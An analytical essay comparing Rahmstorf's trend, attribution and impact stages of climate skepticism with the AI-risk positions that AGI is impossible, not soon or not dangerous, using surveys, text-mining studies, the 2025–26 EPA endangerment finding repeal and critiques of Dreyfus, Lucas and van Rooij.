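# Trend, attribution and impact denial: the stages of climate skepticism and AI risk skepticism compared

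## Three kinds of climate skepticism and their AI counterpart

Climate skepticism is doubt about some part of the scientific case that people are warming the planet and that the warming will do serious harm. AI risk skepticism is doubt that advanced artificial intelligence poses a serious danger of catastrophe. Critics say both kinds of skeptics keep changing their arguments while still concluding that there is little to worry about. On this account, climate skeptics first said that the climate was not warming, then that people were not the cause, and finally that the warming would not be bad. AI risk skeptics, they say, first claimed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, was impossible, then that it would not come soon, and finally that it would not be dangerous.

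Whether the complaint is fair depends on why the arguments changed, which can be hard to tell from outside. Someone has retreated if their old argument failed and they kept the conclusion by taking up a new argument without new evidence for it. Changing position in proportion to the evidence, and giving up or weakening the conclusion where the evidence requires it, is refining a view.

### Rahmstorf's division

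Stefan Rahmstorf, a physicist who studies ocean currents at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, divided climate skeptics into three kinds in a short essay published in German as *Die Klimaskeptiker* (2004) and in English as *The climate sceptics* (2005). Trend skeptics deny that there is global warming. Attribution skeptics accept the warming but attribute it to natural causes. Impact skeptics think it is harmless or even beneficial. SourceWatch, a wiki from the Center for Media and Democracy, quotes the essay at length in its entry *Stefan Rahmstorf*.

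A typical trend skeptic of the time said that the thermometers stood too close to cities. Cities are warmer than the country around them (the "urban heat island"), so a weather station will show warming as a town grows around it, even in a steady climate. Rahmstorf replied that the people who compile the record already correct for this by comparing urban stations with rural neighbors, and that ships' measurements, retreating glaciers and shrinking Arctic sea ice show warming where there are no cities. RealClimate (2004), a blog by climate scientists, cited a 2003 study by Peterson that used satellite images of lights at night in comparing urban with rural American stations and found no statistically significant effect of urbanization on annual temperatures. The reinsurer Swiss Re wrote that errors at individual stations matter much less in a global average, where the remaining uncertainty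 is far smaller than the long-term trend.

Trend skeptics also cited satellite data, and Rahmstorf's answer on this point was less decisive. Analyses of the data gave between 0.08°C and 0.26°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.17°C at the surface, so skeptics could still dispute the rate of warming but not its direction. A stronger check came later from the Berkeley Earth project. The French atmospheric scientist Legras (2013) recounts in *Climate Change Sceptics* that the project's team of physicists, some of them skeptical at the outset, rebuilt the surface record with more stations and a new method. They were surprised to get nearly the same curve as NASA and the other established groups.

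Attribution skeptics already accept the temperature record, so a better record would not persuade them. They usually argue that the climate has always changed, that the sun is responsible, or that the extra carbon dioxide came out of the oceans. RealClimate (2005) explained that a single temperature curve cannot identify the cause of warming. If medieval times had been warmer than today, that would show only that natural causes can warm the planet, which nobody disputes. Researchers instead compare the pattern of warming in space and time with the pattern that each candidate cause would produce. Rahmstorf, in *Alles nur Klimahysterie?*, explains this "fingerprint" method with a pot of water on a stove. Measuring the temperature at different points in the pot reveals whether the heat comes from the burner below or from sunshine on top. Reconstructions of solar activity also count against the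 solar explanation, because they rise until about 1940 and show no significant trend after that. The oceans are not the source of the extra carbon dioxide either, because the increase in the atmosphere equals only 57% of what people have emitted, and the sea and the land have absorbed the rest.

Much attribution skepticism, though, accepts that people contribute to warming but disputes how much. Curry (2017), on the blog of the American climatologist Judith Curry, describes the confirmation hearing of Scott Pruitt, Donald Trump's choice to run the Environmental Protection Agency. Pruitt declined to call global warming a hoax and said that "human activity contributes to that in some manner", but that the precise degree was open to debate. The physicist Richard Lindzen made a more technical argument that observed warming was only a third to a sixth of what climate models imply, so carbon dioxide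 must be a weak influence.

Rahmstorf (2008), in *Anthropogenic Climate Change*, answered Lindzen with a calculation short enough to follow in full. The quantity in dispute is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. A doubling adds 3.7 watts of heating per square meter. Greenhouse gases had so far added 2.6 watts, but measurements showed that 0.6 of those were going into the ocean, which delays the warming at the surface. That leaves 2.0 watts to account for the 0.8°C observed since the late nineteenth century:

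sensitivity = 0.8°C × 3.7 / 2.0 ≈ 1.5°C

Subtracting another watt for the cooling effect of smog particles raises the estimate to 3.0°C. Adding 0.3 watts for a somewhat brighter sun then lowers it to 2.3°C. All three results fall within the range that climate scientists then accepted, 1.5°C to 4.5°C, and are well above the 0.5°C or less that Lindzen proposed. The result depends heavily on the smog term, which Rahmstorf called comparatively uncertain. The calculation refutes a very low sensitivity but is much weaker evidence against a very high one.

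An impact skeptic might say that a warmer world will grow more food over a larger area. Testing that claim requires evidence from damage already visible and from projections. Rahmstorf's essay compares the coming century with the end of the last ice age, when the world warmed by about 5°C over about 5,000 years, with serious consequences for people and ecosystems. A similar change within a century would be about fifty times as fast. Some effects were already measurable. Seawater was growing more acidic as it absorbed carbon dioxide, and satellites recorded a sea-level rise of 3.3 millimeters a year between 1993 and 2006, compared with a best-estimate projection of under 2.

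The evidence on impacts is good but less precise than the evidence on trend and cause. The world was 2–3°C warmer in the Pliocene, three million years ago, and around 2007 Rahmstorf put the sea level of that time at 15 to 25 meters above today's in one account and 25 to 35 in another. Legras sees virtually no doubt that greenhouse gases are causing the warming, but lists the future rate of sea-level rise, the distribution of rain in many regions and the frequency of tropical cyclones among the things climatologists did not know nearly well enough. So there is more room for reasonable doubt about impacts than about the trend. A skeptic who shifts from doubting the trend to doubting the impacts is taking a more defensible position, as one would expect of either an honest person following the evidence or a dishonest one looking for cover.

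### From kinds to stages

Rahmstorf sorted climate skeptics into three camps that existed side by side in 2004 and whose members quarreled with each other on internet forums, "sometimes ferociously". Reading these camps as successive stages adds the claim that the same people moved from one to the next, which a classification cannot support. Rahmstorf did describe a change over time when he called trend skeptics "a gradually vanishing breed". But they could vanish because they change their minds, because they retire, or because journalists stop contacting them. Distinguishing these explanations requires a record of what particular people said at different dates.

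The three positions have a logical order. An attribution skeptic grants the warming that a trend skeptic denies, and an impact skeptic, in the usual reading, grants the human cause as well. Rahmstorf's own wording requires only that an impact skeptic think the warming harmless. Later authors added the acceptance of human causes. The positions therefore run from the most sweeping denial to the narrowest. Yet all of them support the same policy conclusion, that there is no need to cut emissions, because the case for cutting them fails unless the warming is real, people are causing it and the result is harmful.

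Someone who simply dislikes the policy thus has several arguments against it, and can drop one without giving up the conclusion. But three honest people could also reach that conclusion for three different reasons, so sharing it is weak evidence of bad faith, even when their reasons contradict each other.

Two points in Rahmstorf's 2008 chapter complicate the order of the three kinds of skepticism. First, he separates the forecast that emissions will lead to significant warming from the observation that people have already changed the climate noticeably. The forecast does not depend on the observation. It rests on the measured rise in carbon dioxide from about 280 parts per million before industrialization to more than 380, the evidence that the rise is man-made, and the physics of greenhouse gases. It would stand even if natural variability had so far hidden every trace of human influence,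 so trend skeptics would not refute it even if they were right about the temperature record. Second, he argues that ocean acidification alone is sufficient reason to reduce emissions.

The other complication is that the public debate did not have to take up the questions in this order. Campaign Strategy's *Sustaining disbelief*, from a website on campaigning, gives the order as existence, consequence, detection, attribution and response. People asked whether man-made climate change could happen, then whether it would matter, and only then whether anyone could detect it. In that order, doubt about harm is one of the oldest doubts in the debate rather than a last resort.

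### What the British public doubted

*Uncertain Climate* (Poortinga, Spence and colleagues, 2011) measured the three kinds of skepticism in a national sample, with two questions for each. Ipsos MORI interviewed 1,822 people in Britain aged 15 and over, face to face in their homes, between January and March 2010. When asked whether the world's climate was changing, 78% said yes, 15% said no and 6% did not know. The answers to the other questions, split by the response to this one, are below.

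| Answer | Climate is changing (1,427 people) | Climate is not changing (279 people) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain that climate change is really happening | 20% | 63% | 28% |
| Its causes are mainly or entirely natural | 14% | 37% | 18% |
| Disagrees that most scientists think humans are causing it | 17% | 40% | 21% |
| Its seriousness is exaggerated | 31% | 76% | 40% |
| It is uncertain what the effects will be | 69% | 71% | 69% |

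Milder doubts were more common, with 15% of people skeptical of the trend, 18% of attribution and 40% of impact, which fits Rahmstorf's ordering. But the same people often held several doubts at once. Three quarters of those who said the climate was not changing also thought the seriousness of climate change was exaggerated, compared with under a third of those who said it was changing. Poortinga and colleagues found that four of the items, including at least one for each kind, were consistent enough with one another to form a single scale of skepticism, and concluded that the public does not clearly distinguish the kinds. Uncertainty about future effects was the exception. It was almost as common among believers as among doubters, and it hardly counts as skepticism, given how much climatologists don't know about those effects.

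By the table's figures, only about three in ten people who called the problem exaggerated also denied that the climate was changing, so most people who doubted the impacts did not also doubt the trend. Some of the answers are hard to take literally. Among those who said the climate was not changing, 81% went on to pick a cause for its change, and 10% attributed the change mainly or entirely to people. Poortinga and colleagues also found that skeptics felt less certain of their views and more ambivalent than other respondents.

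Skeptics accused of retreating from one position to another may have held both all along. A person can coherently believe that the climate isn't warming and that warming would do no harm if it happened. If they argue the first point one year and the second ten years later, an onlooker will see a change of position when only the emphasis has changed. The survey also offers evidence against the idea that the public moves through the stages in order. In 2005, 4% of Britons said that the climate was not changing, but by 2010, after a cold winter and a scandal over climate scientists' leaked emails, the figure had almost quadrupled.

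### Doubt about the response

Rahmstorf's three kinds leave out people who accept all the science but see no point in acting. *What is climate change scepticism?* (Capstick and Pidgeon, 2013) reports many of them. It draws on discussions with 47 people in Bristol in spring 2010, in five groups that each met twice. Participants questioned the evidence and the scientists, but much of their doubt was about action. One asked, "Me recycling one wine bottle am I really going to save the world?" Others expected nothing from politicians, or thought people too selfish and lazy to change.

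Capstick and Pidgeon put twenty statements to 500 British adults online in February 2011 and found two main clusters of answers that tended to go together. They called one epistemic skepticism, which is doubt about climate change as a scientific and physical fact. They called the other response skepticism, which is doubt that action would be effective or that the issue is relevant to one's life and society. To compare climate with AI, it is useful to define response skepticism more broadly, as doubt that action against an accepted problem would work or be worth taking.

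Respondents who scored high on epistemic skepticism and those who scored high on response skepticism were about equally likely to call themselves climate skeptics, but response skepticism was more strongly associated with a lack of concern. After controlling for the other clusters, its correlation with concern was −0.40, compared with −0.25 for epistemic skepticism. Part of that gap may arise because the response skepticism cluster includes being bored of hearing about climate change and thinking the issue outdated, and people who agree with those statements are unlikely to report much concern. The cluster also includes the view that climate change is a scam, and people who hold that view are unlikely to accept that there is a problem.

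Impact skepticism fitted neither cluster. The statement that "we will be able to cope" with the consequences had weak ties to both, and Capstick and Pidgeon left it out of their typology. It might fall between them because the harm from two degrees of warming depends partly on physics and partly on how well people adapt, so someone who doubts the harm may doubt the science or be confident that people will adapt. These distinctions may mean little to some skeptics. One participant in Bristol called himself a skeptic, citing 1970s predictions of an ice age. He also said that he was not denying that climate change was happening, only that it would be as disastrous as some people made out, and elsewhere that his giving up beef would make no big difference.

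The wording of a survey question can affect the level of skepticism it measures as much as the kind of skepticism it asks about. In the 2011 survey, 43% agreed that climate change is "just a natural fluctuation". A year earlier, only 18% of the Poortinga sample chose mainly or entirely natural causes from a list of five answers. The samples differed, and opinion may have moved a little, but the most likely explanation is that the list included a mixture of human and natural causes, which 46% chose.

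### The terms on the AI side

The AI sequence mixes two kinds of claim. "Impossible" and "not soon" are capability claims, which are about what AI can do or will be able to do, and when. Examples are "No computer will ever understand a joke" and "AGI is at least fifty years away". "Not dangerous" is a danger claim, which is about how likely capable AI is to cause great harm.

People can hold any combination of views about AI's capabilities and its dangers. One person may expect safe AGI within five years, while another may think AGI would be lethal but is centuries away. So a new AI system can disprove someone's claim about capability, and that person can still consistently hold the same view about danger.

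AI risk skepticism covers doubt about catastrophe for any reason, so it includes all three positions, each with its own arguments. As with climate skepticism, the positions have a rough logical order. Someone who says "not soon" grants that AGI is possible, and someone who says "not dangerous" can also grant that it is near. Any of the three, if true, weakens the case for urgent precautions. A person who accepts the danger but thinks regulation or safety research would be useless or cost too much is a response skeptic, not an AI risk skeptic.

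The word "skeptic" is disputed. In *Alles nur Klimahysterie?* Rahmstorf says it is inaccurate for the people it usually describes, because a real skeptic accepts good evidence and these people, like creationists, do not. Some scholars prefer "denial" for the same set of beliefs. In *Analyzing people who talk about AGW denialism*, Curry (2012) objected to academics who apply the word "denier" to anyone who does not accept man-made warming as a reason for massive cuts in emissions. Curry wrote that these academics overlook that skepticism may concern the science, the impacts or the proposed policies. These categories are close to those of Rahmstorf and the Cardiff researchers.

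Below, "skeptic" means anyone who doubts one of the claims at issue about climate or AI, whatever their motive and whether or not the doubt is well founded. "Denier" appears only where a named writer uses it or where the word itself is the subject.

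## Whether climate skeptics moved from one stage to the next

If skeptics retreated stage by stage, doubt about the trend should have faded first from their texts, then doubt about human causes, while doubt about harm grew. The same people should also have moved from one stage to the next. Researchers have sorted several hundred thousand articles, blog posts and videos by skeptics and found that the emphasis did move, but mostly toward attacks on climate policy and climate scientists, neither of which is among Rahmstorf's three kinds of skepticism. There is much less evidence on whether individuals moved, because nearly all of these studies count claims rather than follow people.

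### Think tanks and blogs

The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap made the first large count of skeptics' arguments, reading 224 documents that 14 conservative think tanks produced between 1990 and 1997. They found that 71% criticized the evidence for warming, 62.1% argued against climate policy, and 13.4% claimed that warming would be beneficial. Since the first two figures add up to 133%, at least 33% of the documents attacked both the science and the policy, so response skepticism was present from the start.

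By 2013 some environmentalists were saying that "climate policy sceptics" had replaced those who rejected the science. Boussalis and Coan (2016), in *Text-Mining the Signals of Climate Change Doubt*, tested this on 16,028 documents that 19 North American think tanks and similar groups put online between January 1998 and August 2013. They used a topic model, a program that finds topics, or groups of words that tend to occur together, and treats each document as a mixture of them. They kept 47 topics and labeled each science or policy. The science label had a precision of 94% and a recall of 96% when checked against 300 documents that two people had coded by hand.

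Discussion of both science and policy grew until the winter of 2009–10 and then declined. From 2012, there was more discussion of science than of policy. Boussalis and Coan concluded that the era of science denial was not over. But much of the relative rise in discussion of science came from one group, CO2Science, which mostly publishes reviews of scientific papers. It supplied 29% of the documents but under 10% of the words, and Boussalis and Coan's measure weighted short reviews and long reports equally. Without CO2Science, the amounts of discussion of science and policy were much closer, though discussion of science still seemed to be rising after 2012.

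Contrary to the familiar story, the Heartland Institute, one of the most prolific think tanks in the sample, published steadily more about science and less about policy from 2002 onward. That year, the strategist Frank Luntz urged Republicans in a leaked memo to "continue to make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue".

This study cannot show movement between Rahmstorf's three kinds of skepticism, because its science label covers all of them. The label includes topics on temperature stations, solar activity and plant growth, as well as scientists' misconduct and the integrity of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses the research. A topic model also does not detect which side a document takes, so Boussalis and Coan assumed that a think tank writing about the Medieval Warm Period was arguing for natural causes. That assumption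 is plausible for a think tank of this kind.

Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, instead counted specific claims in five categories: it's not happening, it's not us, it's not bad, solutions won't work, and the science or the climate movement is unreliable. Coders labeled 87,178 paragraphs by hand, and the team trained a classifier on the results. They ran it on about 4.6 million paragraphs from 20 think tanks and 33 blogs, dating from 1998 to 2020, and found claims in 515,005 of them.

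In the early years, the think tanks attacked solutions about as often as they attacked the science and the climate movement. After 2008, they consistently attacked solutions most often. Blogs always focused mostly on discrediting the science and scientists, although their attacks on policy also grew. The first three categories, which roughly match Rahmstorf's, held steady or declined in relative terms. Within those three, the most common claim on both think tank sites and blogs was that natural cycles cause climate change.

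The timing suggests that politics had more to do with the change than evidence did. Democrats took control of both houses of Congress in 2007, and Barack Obama campaigned the next year on a promise of climate legislation. In the second quarter of 2009, when the House narrowly passed a bill to cap emissions, over 40% of the think tanks' claims were about the harm done by climate policy. Think tanks have good reason to attack a bill before Congress votes on it, whether or not they have just lost an argument about temperature records. But attacks on solutions remained the most common claims after the bill failed, so a single vote does not explain the whole change.

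The newer arguments did not always have better evidence, either. The claim that clean energy won't work reached its highest share in the second quarter of 2020, after years of steep declines in the cost of renewable energy.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Boussalis and Coan counted attacks on scientists as science, while Coan and colleagues put them in a separate category. Attacks on solutions could therefore be the largest category in the later study and still trail "science" in the earlier one. Counting paragraphs instead of documents also gives less weight to a group that publishes thousands of short reviews, and the later study covers seven more years.

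### YouTube and television

The largest shift appears in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *The New Climate Denial* (2024). The Center is a campaign group that wants YouTube to stop placing ads on videos that deny climate science or attack climate solutions. Its researchers ran the classifier from the 2021 study on transcripts of 12,058 videos that 96 channels posted between January 2018 and September 2023, and found 34,692 claims. They called the first two categories Old Denial and the other three New Denial. Old Denial fell from 65% of claims in 2018 to 30% in 2023.

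| Claim | Change in share of all claims, 2018 to 2023 |
|---|---|
| Global warming is not happening | −34.3 points |
| Humans are not the cause | −0.8 points |
| The impacts are not bad | +1.6 points |
| Solutions won't work | +21.4 points |
| The science or the movement is unreliable | +12.0 points |

Doubt about human causes and doubt about harm each changed by less than two points. If skeptics had moved from one stage to the next, doubt about human causes should have risen and then fallen, and doubt about harm should have grown. The drop in the first row is about as large as the combined drop in the claims that the weather is too cold for global warming, that an ice age is coming, and that the ice isn't melting. Mostly, these channels shifted their attention from cold weather to wind farms, carbon taxes and environmentalists.

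Denial that the planet is warming may have fallen because record heat made the cold-weather claims look silly. Google's ad policy may also have contributed, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. Google promised in 2021 to stop funding climate denial, and its policy bars ads on videos that deny warming or its human causes. The policy therefore covers both kinds of Old Denial, yet doubt about human causes barely fell. The Center also found that YouTube was still running ads on such videos.

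The categories match Rahmstorf's less closely than they appear to. The claim that extreme weather isn't increasing comes under "not happening", though many people would call it a doubt about impacts. The claim that the climate is not very sensitive to carbon dioxide comes under "not bad", though Lindzen used it to argue that carbon dioxide is a weak influence. The classifier also makes mistakes. Two reviewers both accepted its label for 78% of a test sample, and they could see the label while judging, which probably raised that figure.

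James Painter, who studies news coverage of climate change at Oxford, has looked for the same distinction in the mainstream media. In a 2023 paper, he and his colleagues examined how television channels in Australia, Brazil, Sweden, Britain and the United States covered the IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science. They found little doubt about the science on mainstream channels and more on right-wing ones, while doubt about the response appeared on both. This fits the think tank and YouTube results, but it describes coverage of only one report. The politicians and business people who worry on air about the cost of a policy may also never have doubted the science.

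### The composition effect

All these counts share a weakness as evidence of retreat. A group's statements can change because different people are speaking, even if no individual has changed their mind (a composition effect).

Suppose ten commentators write about climate. Six doubt the warming trend, and four accept the science but think climate policy is useless. Each position gets a score for how much it concedes: 0 for trend skepticism, 1 for attribution, 2 for impact and 3 for response. Over ten years, four of the trend skeptics retire and six new response skeptics start writing.

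| | First year | Tenth year |
|---|---|---|
| Trend skeptics (score 0) | 6 | 2 |
| Response skeptics (score 3) | 4 | 10 |
| Average score | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Share who doubt the trend | 60% | 17% |

No skeptic has conceded anything, even though the average has more than doubled. A reader who remembers only the general tone of the two years would wrongly think skeptics had stopped denying the warming.

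The same thing can happen without anyone joining or leaving. If each of the original ten makes 10 videos in the first year, the six trend deniers make 60 of the 100 videos. If the four response skeptics later make 40 videos each and the trend deniers still make 10 each, the share of videos denying the trend falls to 60 out of 220, or 27%.

Both effects could have influenced the Center's figures, because its researchers pooled the claims from all 96 channels. The psychologist Jordan Peterson, for example, rarely posted climate denial before 2021 and then posted a great deal, most of it New Denial. This raised the New Denial share even though he had not abandoned an older argument. To avoid this problem, a researcher would compare only channels that were active in both 2018 and 2023 and weight them equally.

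BlazeTV is better evidence for a real change, because the Center found the shift from Old to New Denial within that one channel. BlazeTV's founder, Glenn Beck, claimed in 2010 that there had been "zero warming for over a decade" and later accused the Biden administration of using climate change as a pretext for control. But the channel has several hosts, so its output can change with its lineup. The Center also cites a post denying that climate change caused "ANY wildfires" as an example of Beck's New Denial, although its own list puts the claim that extreme weather isn't linked to climate change under Old Denial.

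### People who changed and people who did not

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, is the best-known skeptic to have gone through the stages in order. He had doubted the quality of the surface temperature record before leading the Berkeley Earth project to rebuild it. In 2011 he accepted that the world was warming and that earlier estimates of the rate had been right. In a July 2012 *New York Times* article, he called himself a converted skeptic and wrote that humans were "almost entirely the cause" of the warming. He still thought that many claims about damage, such as those linking individual hurricanes to warming, were exaggerated or wrong.

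Muller's changes of position match the sequence from trend to attribution to impact, but he announced each change, gave the evidence for it and dropped the conclusion that the evidence had undermined. The evidence for the second change was weaker than for the first. Muller's team compared the temperature curve with records of solar activity, volcanic eruptions and carbon dioxide, and found that carbon dioxide matched best. A single temperature curve is weak evidence about causes, and Judith Curry, who had worked on the project's earlier papers, called the analysis oversimplified.

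Muller's views may also have changed less than the word "converted" implies. In a 2004 article attacking a famous reconstruction of past temperatures, he had already written that he was concerned about global warming and thought human carbon dioxide emissions might contribute to it.

Anthony Watts, whose blog Watts Up With That? was known for criticizing the placement of weather stations, reacted differently to the same evidence. In March 2011, before he knew the results, Watts promised to accept whatever the Berkeley project found, even if it proved him wrong. When the results came out that October, he rejected them, objecting that the team had publicized its papers before peer review and had analyzed 60 years of data when he thought 30 was appropriate.

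"Lukewarmers" say they have no need to convert because they already accept that the planet is warming and that people are largely responsible. They expect the warming to be slow and the harm small. The British writer Matt Ridley took the label in a 2015 article in the *Times* of London, where he described how his views had changed. He had thought global warming a serious threat when he was science editor of the *Economist* in the 1980s, but later came to think it was not. Curry also moved toward skepticism. In 2005 she co-authored a well-known paper reporting that the strongest hurricanes had become more common as the oceans warmed, and within a few years she was a leading critic of the IPCC.

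Neither Ridley nor Curry fits the pattern of a skeptic who first denied the warming trend and then retreated to a weaker claim. Lukewarmers can therefore fairly object when critics treat their position as such a retreat. Ridley's YouTube channel is one of the Center's 96, so a person who has accepted human-caused warming for decades would count as part of a "new" denial. A person's old writings can settle whether they always held the lukewarm view.

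The lukewarmer position depends largely on a low climate sensitivity. A value of 1.5°C was within the accepted range when Rahmstorf calculated it, but in 2021 the IPCC narrowed the likely range to between 2.5°C and 4°C, so 1.5°C is now much harder to defend.

### Where trend denial persists

Doubt about the trend has become less common but has not disappeared. Boussalis and Coan cite a study of 203 op-eds from 2007 to 2010 in which almost two thirds claimed that warming was not happening. Think tanks were turning to policy in those same years, so the answer depends a good deal on which sources one examines. In a 2021 video that the Center quotes, the narrator said, "Every key data point now indicates a cooling planet." John Cook, one of the designers of the five categories, wrote on Skeptical Science (2021) that the misleading arguments of the early 1990s were still the ones in circulation.

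One version of trend denial is easy to revive, because a few cooler years after a record hot one are enough for someone to claim that temperatures have been flat since then. The Heartland Institute wrote in May 2013 that temperatures had been flat for about 15 years, a period that began in 1998, when a strong El Niño had pushed them up.

President Donald Trump also made a sweeping denial in September 2025, when he told the United Nations that climate change was the "greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world". By then his administration was preparing a narrower argument.

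### Arguments in official use

The case concerned the endangerment finding, the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. American limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles are based on it, and those for power plants and oil wells are based on similar findings.

In 2025 the US Department of Energy asked five outside scientists, John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer, to write a critical assessment of mainstream climate science. In their July report, the Climate Working Group, as they became known, accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet. But they argued that models tend to exaggerate the warming and that natural variability makes the human share hard to isolate. They also argued that most kinds of extreme weather show no long-term trend in the United States, that warming will probably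 cost less than people think, and that American emission cuts would have an undetectably small effect. They thus raised doubts about attribution, impact and response together, without disputing the warming itself. In September the US National Academies reviewed the evidence and concluded that the Environmental Protection Agency's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare was accurate, and that the case for it had since grown stronger.

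The EPA's reasons changed between its proposal and its decision, according to a timeline by the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. In August 2025 the agency proposed to rescind the finding on four grounds:

- The Clean Air Act gives it no authority over pollutants without direct local or regional effects.
- Emissions from new American vehicles are too small to endanger anyone.
- Regulating them is costly and futile.
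- The science of causes and effects is too uncertain, a point for which the agency relied on the Climate Working Group.

The timeline lists only the first three as grounds for the final decision, which the EPA published on February 18, 2026. Less than three weeks earlier, a federal court ruled that the Climate Working Group had broken a law requiring open meetings, open records and a fair balance of views.

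This may be partly a retreat from science to policy, but the three remaining arguments were in the proposal from the beginning, and the agency had a legal reason to prefer them. If courts agree that the Clean Air Act gives the EPA no authority over greenhouse gases, future administrations won't be able to use the act to regulate them either. A ruling that the science was uncertain in 2026 wouldn't stop a future administration from doing so.

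The futility argument did get a new basis. In a court motion of July 29, states, cities and environmental groups complained that the EPA had first based it on the working group's draft report, then substituted "a new analysis, built on previously undisclosed methodologies" for the final rule. Francis Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, quotes the motion in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) and thinks the complaint trivial. The same post on Watts Up With That? dismisses 0.007°C of avoided warming as too small to matter or even to measure. This is response skepticism, and it concedes a good deal, because calculating the warming a rule would avoid requires assuming that emissions cause warming. The argument is weak because it would excuse almost any single source of emissions, however large their sum.

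The repeal for vehicles took effect on April 20, 2026 (Chemnick 2026, *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*). Health and environmental groups, 24 states and others are challenging it in the federal appeals court in Washington. In mid-August, six months after the first suits, the court had still not set a schedule for the main briefs, and Watts Up With That? complained about the delay.

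In September the EPA also repealed Biden-era limits on carbon pollution from power plants. *Trump’s EPA Rolled Back the ‘Endangerment Finding.’ We’re Taking Them to Court* (2026), by the environmental law group Earthjustice, adds that the agency is moving to repeal the endangerment finding for power plants. It describes this repeal as a proposal in one place and as already done in another. A proposal is more likely, because Chemnick's *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback* (2026) had said to expect one. Earthjustice is already suing over the vehicle repeal and has promised to fight the power plant repeal too.

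The administration's legal argument also conflicts with one it is making in another case. Boulder, Colorado, is suing oil companies for climate damages, and the Supreme Court scheduled the case for argument on October 5, 2026. The Justice Department has sided with the companies, arguing that regulating greenhouse gases is the EPA's job, not the state courts'. Michael Gerrard, a climate law specialist at Columbia University, told Chemnick that the repeal of the endangerment finding undercuts this position. The department could still argue that climate change crosses state and national borders and is therefore a federal matter under the Constitution, even if the federal government does nothing about it, but Gerrard called that argument "just weaker".

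## Impossible, not soon, not dangerous: the three AI positions

By 1966, people had already defended all three positions that critics now describe as stages of a retreat. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that people might give a machine a purpose they did not really want and then fail to stop it in time. Arthur Samuel, whose computer program had learned to play checkers, replied in the same journal that "a machine is not a genie" and has no will of its own. A year later the Oxford philosopher John Lucas published an argument that no machine could equal a human mind. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the American government, saw no prospect of useful machine translation soon. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence* that American funding for AI research shrank significantly afterward.

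"Not dangerous" was therefore in print before the best-known argument for "impossible", so the positions did not appear in their logical order. They have coexisted ever since. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021) sorted more than thirty objections to worrying about AI and listed "Too Far", "Superintelligence is Impossible" and "Superintelligence Would (Probably) Not Be Catastrophic" as separate entries that different people held at the same time. Some individuals may still have moved from one position to the next, but that would not show how good the arguments are.

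### "Impossible"

Some people who say AGI is impossible mean that no machine could ever match people. Others mean that the current method will not produce AGI, though a better one might. Only the first claim would permanently rule out danger from AGI, and only one of the four best-known arguments supports it.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI research of the 1960s, in which programmers tried to write down human knowledge as facts and rules. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he argued that skilled people do not follow rules. A chess master sees at once which few moves deserve thought, and a driver does not calculate when to change gear. Rules also need other rules for deciding when they apply, and so on without end. A computer that has only rules cannot escape this regress, whereas people can because their bodies, needs and upbringing make some things in a situation stand out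 as relevant.

Dreyfus's attack on rules has held up well. Programs built from hand-written rules never acquired common sense, and most researchers gave them up for neural networks, which learn from examples. But the same change undermined his conclusion, because nobody writes rules of relevance into a network. It picks up patterns from many cases, which is close to how Dreyfus thought people become skilled. In the 1992 edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he granted that networks avoided his objection to rules, but argued that they would not generalize as people do without something like a human body and human needs. Language models have no bodies, yet they generalize well enough to write software and hold conversations, so the revised premise looks wrong for those skills, though it may still hold for some physical ones. Both versions of his argument are about the method used to build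 AI. Dreyfus accepted that a computer could in principle simulate the physics of a brain, though he thought the calculation hopelessly large.

Lucas's argument is the sweeping one. Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that any consistent system of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic, call it F, leaves some true sentence G unprovable. Lucas, and later the physicist Roger Penrose in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), reasoned roughly as follows:

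1. If a mind is a machine, its mathematical reasoning amounts to some formal system F.
2. F cannot prove its own sentence G.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mind is not F, and the same goes for every other system.

Step 3 is the weak one. The mathematician can prove only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. Dropping the "if" requires knowing that F is consistent, and nobody knows this about a system complicated enough to describe their own reasoning. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection to an earlier version of the argument in 1960, and most logicians accept it. People also contradict themselves, and Gödel's theorem does not cover inconsistent systems.

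Even a sound version of the argument would have little bearing on AGI, because a machine that could never assert its own Gödel sentence might still surpass people at all the mathematics they care about and at every other task.

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), by Iris van Rooij and colleagues, reaches a narrower conclusion. They accept that thinking may be a kind of computation, but dispute that engineers could produce human-like intelligence by training on human behavior. They imagine an engineer who can draw as many examples as they like from a distribution of situations paired with the ways a person might respond. The engineer must find a program of limited length that responds acceptably even slightly more often than chance would. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that, given a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient method can do this for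 every possible distribution. They infer that learning human-like intelligence from data would take an astronomical amount of time and computing.

The problem with the proof is that it covers "every possible distribution", while human behavior is one particular, highly structured distribution. A problem that is hopeless in general can still have easy cases, just as one million is easy to factor even though nobody knows an efficient way to factor every large number. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy made this objection in a 2024 reply, adding that the proof leaves out learning methods' built-in preferences for some patterns over others. The proof also uses nothing specific to people, so the same reasoning would rule out learning the behavior of any complicated thing from examples. Language models already respond acceptably in conversation far more often than chance, which suggests that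 at least this part of human behavior is not one of the hard cases.

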